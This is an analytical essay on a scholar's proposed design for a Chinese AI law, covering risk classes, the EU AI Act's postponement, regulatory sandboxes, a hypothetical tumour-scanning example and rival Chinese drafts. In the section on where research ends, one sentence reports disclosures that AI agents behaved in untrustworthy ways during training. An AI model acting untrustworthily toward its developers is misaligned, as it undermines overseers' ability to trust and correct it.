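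Revising the risk classes works better for self-driving cars than for hiring systems. Crashes leave records, so a regulator can see whether the cars have become safer. An employer rarely finds out that an applicant it rejected would have been excellent, so a hiring system could look safer every year while making the same mistakes. Firms would also lose some of the predictability that makes risk classes attractive.

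China could adjust rules to context without ranking every system. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that a Chinese standard for automated decisions, due to take effect that October, included special requirements for settings such as employment and loan approvals. An employer would only need to know that it is hiring, which is much easier than working out a level of risk.

### The 2026 postponement

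The EU has since delayed the high-risk duties in its Act, the part that matters most to this argument. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses, including hiring, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law to 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

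When the Commission proposed the delay, it pointed out that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. This slightly supports Lin's first objection, because the EU had settled its classes before it had worked out what the duties meant in practice. But hiring stayed on the list, and slow committees or pressure from industry could have delayed a well-designed law too. The delay also can't show whether the classes allow too much harm, because no employer has yet had to follow the hiring rules, and useful evidence is unlikely before 2028.

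The same amendment also bans AI apps that make fake nude images of people, starting on 2 December 2026. Legislators had left these apps off the original list of banned practices, which shows how easily a list can miss a serious harm. They did, however, correct the omission in only about two years.

### Did Lin change position?

Lin's two positions can fit together. The earlier proposal deals with a fairly narrow group, automated decision algorithms, and how to choose suitable rules for each, while the 2024 article is about the foundation of a whole AI law. Someone can want a regulator to check lending models more closely than song recommendations and still think risk classes are a poor basis for the entire statute. Lin's 2024 wording leaves room for this, because an approach that isn't the obvious choice may still be useful for part of the task of regulating AI.

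Lin still wants the law to treat different uses differently. In the 2024 abstract, Lin says the law should respond to how the order of values changes between settings. Xu and Zhang use almost the same phrase to defend adjustable risk levels, but Lin relies instead on flexible rights and duties, especially new rights, and on trial rules such as regulatory sandboxes.

But Lin may also have become more sceptical between 2022 and 2024, as the EU's draft became law. Lin doesn't say in the abstract whether risk should keep a smaller role. If Lin still wants lighter duties for low-risk algorithms, the complaint about letting harm happen also applies to Lin's own scheme.

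## Lin's design for a Chinese AI law

Lin's alternative to a law built on risk classes starts from the idea that AI is two kinds of technology at once. The abstract of the 2024 article describes AI as a specialised technology (专精科技), meaning a field of research and development in its own right, and an enabling technology (赋能科技), meaning a tool that changes how people do other things, such as lending or medicine. Lin thinks this combination sets AI apart from earlier technology. That seems too strong, because electricity was also a field of research and changed almost every trade. But the design works even if AI isn't unique, as long as research and use need different rules.

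Lin argues that an AI law should be both a law on science and technology and a law on applications, and that no single theory should guide it. A theory that suits research would protect scientists' freedom but do little for a hospital patient, while one that suits hospitals would burden a laboratory whose work hasn't affected anyone yet.

### Rules for research

As a law on science and technology, Lin's AI law would respect the autonomy of research and make ethics part of development. It would also remove institutional barriers and promote the technology. Lin gives no worked example in the abstract, so the example below of how the outline would apply is invented.

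A university team in Hangzhou wants to build a program that marks possible tumours on chest scans. Autonomy means the team chooses its own methods and doesn't need an official to approve the design. Making ethics part of development means dealing with problems early. If nearly all the training scans come from big city hospitals, the program may do worse on patients from the countryside. The team can correct this much more easily while collecting scans than after a hospital has bought the program. Government departments have already issued trial measures on ethics review for AI, which Lin's proposal could build on.

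This team's main barrier is getting data, because it needs scans from many hospitals and each has reasons not to share them. Guangzhou's draft AI regulation is one example of how a law might promote sharing. The city would open up public data in fields including health care and publish a yearly list of high-quality datasets to build, according to 金羊网 (2026) in *广州拟为人工智能立法* ("Guangzhou Plans to Legislate on AI"). But the PIPL treats health data as sensitive and requires separate consent when a company or hospital relies on consent to use it. The patients whose scans are used therefore have rights from the start of research, and a law that promotes data sharing has to respect those rights.

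### Rules for applications

As a law on applications, the AI law would respond to what Lin calls functional alienation (功能异化), which happens when a technology distorts the function of the activity it enters. Suppose a hospital buys a program that marks tumours on scans so that its radiologists miss fewer of them. A year later, managers notice how fast the program is and halve the time allowed for each scan. The radiologists start approving whatever it marks. The program is still as accurate as when it arrived, so testing it again wouldn't reveal that the radiologists have stopped forming their own opinions.

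Lin's first response is a flexible framework of abstract rights and duties, including new rights. An abstract duty, such as a duty to take reasonable care, has no fixed content until it is applied to a setting. An emergency department and a screening clinic could owe patients the same duty but have to do quite different things to meet it. Lin doesn't name the new rights in the paper's abstract. One candidate would be a right to have a doctor read the scan independently, which would directly address the hospital's problem.

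According to *AI立法地方探路* (2026) ("Local Governments Explore AI Legislation"), a report in the Chinese newsweekly 瞭望, a provincial draft from Jiangsu would similarly require AI providers to explain algorithmic decisions in health care and some other fields when a person whose rights are at stake asks. The requirement covers decisions that may affect someone's interests, so it is broader than the right to an explanation in the PIPL, which applies only to decisions with a major effect.

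Lin's second response is experimentalist governance, which means making provisional rules, watching how they work and revising them. Lin proposes two ways of doing this. In a regulatory sandbox, a hospital would try the program on a limited group of patients under adjusted rules while a regulator watched. With delegated rule-making, the legislature would set the aims and let an agency or a local government write the details and change them later.

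This approach suits medical imaging better than hiring, because mistakes in imaging are often discovered later. A tumour that both the program and the doctor missed usually keeps growing, and a later scan may show it. The regulator can count such cases and tighten the rules.

### From laboratory to hospital

Lin's outline would apply to the imaging program roughly as follows. The stages and their places in the outline are an interpretation.

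| Stage | What happens | Part of Lin's law | Other rules that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | The team trains the program on 80,000 old scans | Research | Data protection and ethics review |
| Silent test | The program reads new scans, but doctors don't see the results | Research | Data protection and ethics review |
| Supervised trial | Doctors at one hospital see the results and can act on them | Applications, in a sandbox | Rules on trials of medical devices |
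| Routine use | Hospitals across the province buy the program | Applications, with full rights and duties | Device registration and liability for harm |
| Retraining | The team improves the program with scans from those hospitals | Both | Data protection and possibly a change to the registration |

The supervised trial shows why Lin's two kinds of experiment depend on each other. 瞭望 reports that draft regulations in Nanjing and Hangzhou would allow limited pilots of innovative technologies whose risks are still uncertain. But China's national rules regulate diagnostic software as a medical device, and a city can't waive them. The Hangzhou team might therefore enter the city's sandbox and still have to comply in full with the rules it most wanted adjusted.

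Only a national body can change that. China's Legislation Law lets the national legislature suspend parts of a statute in a set area for a set time, and lets the State Council, the central government, do the same with its own regulations. In 2018 the State Council used this kind of arrangement to let Hainan province approve urgently needed foreign devices for one medical zone. An AI law with delegated powers could make such trials more routine.

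### Where research ends

Lin's law needs a boundary between research and application. A good one is the point at which someone can act on the program's results. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts research before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. If application instead began only when the team sold the program, the supervised trial would count as research, although a surgeon might operate on someone because of the program's results. If it began whenever the team used patients' data, almost all medical AI research would count as application.

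Retraining falls on both sides of any line between research and application, because the hospital is using the program and supplying research data at the same time. Patients' rights would have to come first, or a company could escape the stricter rules by calling its product a permanent experiment. Guangzhou's draft avoids this problem for some serious dangers, because its prohibitions cover both research and application. For example, it prohibits running a medical assistance system without an effective way for people to intervene.

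Some dangers also arise before anyone uses a system. 瞭望 mentions recent disclosures that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, behaved in untrustworthy ways during training. Research autonomy is a sensible starting point for a team studying chest scans, but much less so for a company training powerful agents. Lin doesn't discuss generative AI or large models in the paper's abstract, so the general praise of autonomy there isn't evidence of a position on them. Luo and Hong, in *Construction of Regulatory Sandbox for Generative AI*, propose a sandbox for generative AI and complain that Chinese research on sandboxes has mostly dealt with financial technology.

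### Who chooses between values

Lin wants the ranking of values to vary with the context, and the imaging program provides a concrete example. Suppose 10,000 people have a scan and 50 of them have a tumour. On a sensitive setting, the program detects 48 of the tumours but raises false alarms for 900 healthy people. On a stricter setting, it detects 40 tumours and raises 200 false alarms. The stricter setting spares 700 people a frightening and needless follow-up but misses eight more tumours.

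Engineers can calculate these numbers, but they can't say which setting is right. If the law doesn't address the setting, the company will probably choose it, and may care most about how the program looks in its marketing. If the law creates only an abstract right to careful treatment, a court will decide years later, in a case about one patient whose tumour the program missed, without the 700 people who avoided a false alarm in the courtroom. A health agency could consider both groups beforehand and ask patients what they would prefer, so delegated rule-making suits this choice better than a new right does.

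Lin's abstract doesn't specify who should have the final say. Dai Xin, a law professor at Peking University, says in a Legal Daily interview (2026), *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* ("Give Prominence to Encouraging Innovation and Supporting Development"), that an AI law should set out who decides each kind of governance question and by what procedure. Without such a rule, "flexible" could easily mean that whoever acts first decides.

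### Certainty for companies and patients

Flexible rules make it hard for companies to plan. A company that sells the imaging program can't tell in advance how much explanation a court will expect, and a provisional rule may change after the company has designed its product around it. Large firms can pay lawyers to keep track of the rules, but a small university company may not be able to. Dai proposes a fixed safety floor, some room for mistakes above it, and clear routes to compliance. Lin's design could include the same floor without losing much flexibility, especially if regulators announced in advance when they would review the provisional rules.

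Patients have the most to lose in the sandbox. Zhang Guangwei (2024), in *欧盟人工智能监管沙盒制度的功能、局限及其启示* ("The EU's AI Regulatory Sandboxes"), criticizes the EU's system for lacking grounds for reducing participants' liability for harm. Zhang also wants China to set clear responsibilities, protect data and have rules for leaving the sandbox. Xu Lei, in *实验主义治理* ("Experimentalist Governance"), also includes exemption from liability and protection of rights among the mechanisms China needs.

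It is reasonable to exempt a company from fines if it follows the trial plan and reports its mistakes honestly, but not to exempt it from damages. Under the Civil Code, a patient harmed by a defective medical device can claim compensation from the manufacturer or the hospital. If a sandbox removed that claim, injured patients would bear the losses from an experiment run for other people's benefit.

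Other countries haven't agreed on a model to copy. According to its abstract, *静态到敏捷* ("From Static to Agile", Lü Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares AI sandboxes in nine countries and finds that they differ in their legal authority and in the limits on what a sandbox may do.

### Rival designs

In the abstract of *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?"), Zhang Linghan (2024), a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, proposes a law that puts people first but whose main aim is to promote development. It would consist of general provisions, much like the opening part of a civil code, and legislators would complete the system step by step. Lin also wants the law to promote development and leaves details for later. The two designs differ once the imaging program reaches patients. The law's purpose then changes under Lin's design, while under Zhang Linghan's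 it is still mainly development, and only the principle of putting people first counterbalances this aim.

General provisions can still have practical consequences. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft by Zhang, Yang and other scholars, would make developers, providers and users liable in various situations and allow training on copyrighted material in most cases. A law-firm guide, Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, describes this draft as risk-based, the approach Lin considers inadequate. It also describes a rival draft, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, that includes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities.

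Mei Xiaying argues in the abstract of *人工智能立法的基本问题* ("The Fundamental Issues of AI Legislation", 2025) that the time for a unified AI law hasn't fully come. According to Mei, lawyers are still changing how they think about legislation, the law responds to technology late and only in part, and a unified law for a new field has to offer something both new and systematic. Mei would eventually build such a law around deep learning algorithms and the relationship between people and machines.

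Mei also argues that current ideas of transparency, accountability and explainability can't form a consistent theory until researchers solve the black box problem. If so, some of Lin's new rights might entitle patients to explanations that no hospital can give. This objection is only partly convincing, because a hospital can tell a patient whether a doctor read the scan and how many tumours the program usually misses without knowing why the program marked a particular spot.

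Lin has more trouble meeting Mei's demand for something new and systematic. China's existing statute on scientific and technological progress could contain the rules for research, and medical law could contain the rules for hospitals. Lin's best answer is probably that these statutes don't cover the overlap between research and use, and that experiments need powers granted at the national level. That is a good argument for a short AI law, but it doesn't obviously justify a long one.

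In the abstract of *我国人工智能立法的模式选择与制度展开* ("Choosing a Model for China's AI Legislation"), Hu Ming and Hong Tao (2024) suggest a compromise in which a basic law has two branches, one promoting the industry and one setting technical standards. Zhou Hanhua (2024), in the abstract of *论我国人工智能立法的定位* ("On the Positioning of China's AI Legislation"), prefers small, flexible steps because the damage from a one-size-fits-all law would be hard to undo. Lin's provisional rules would reduce this danger if regulators do revise them.

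### Chinese legislation in late 2026

China still had no unified AI law on 4 November 2026. That day, following a press conference at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, Caixin (2026) reported that the government planned to speed up AI legislation (*中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, "China to Speed Up Basic, Comprehensive AI Legislation"). The State Council had already included an AI law in its 2023 legislative plan, but according to Legal 500, no official draft has appeared.

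The plans for 2026, both published on 11 May, differ in urgency. The State Council's plan, as quoted in Legal Daily, calls for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The National People's Congress Standing Committee, which passes most national laws, plans research and drafting, with a review only if circumstances allow. None of the ten bills before the committee in August was an AI law, according to the list in People's Daily (2026), *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* ("Bills for the Standing Committee's Next Session").

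One of the ten, the revised road traffic bill, did regulate AI in a particular field. It would allow self-driving cars on the road only after they pass a test on traffic rules and their owners register them, People's Daily reported in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* ("Standing Committee Reviews Several Bills and Reports"). If a car broke the rules, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible. Car makers can plan around a rule like that far more easily than around an abstract duty. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily that China's general path is to make rules for separate fields first and a unified law when conditions are ready. In practice, this approach is closer to Mei's position than to Lin's.

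Local governments are moving faster. 紫牛新闻 (2026) reported in *事关江苏人工智能产业发展* ("On the Development of Jiangsu's AI Industry") that Jiangsu's draft had its first reading in July 2026 and should go to a final vote in early 2027. According to 瞭望, the local drafts commonly require advance assessment for high-risk uses and set lighter disclosure duties for the rest. Pilots in Nanjing and Hangzhou deal with cases where the risk is unclear. Lin wants sandboxes like these pilots but has doubts about risk classes.

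There is no evidence that Lin influenced any of these texts. 瞭望 says the sandbox clauses turn existing local practice into law, which is a simpler explanation for the resemblance. Caixin's report has a keyword for a "Zhejiang University version" of an AI law, and Lin worked at that university in 2022, but this doesn't show that Lin helped write it.
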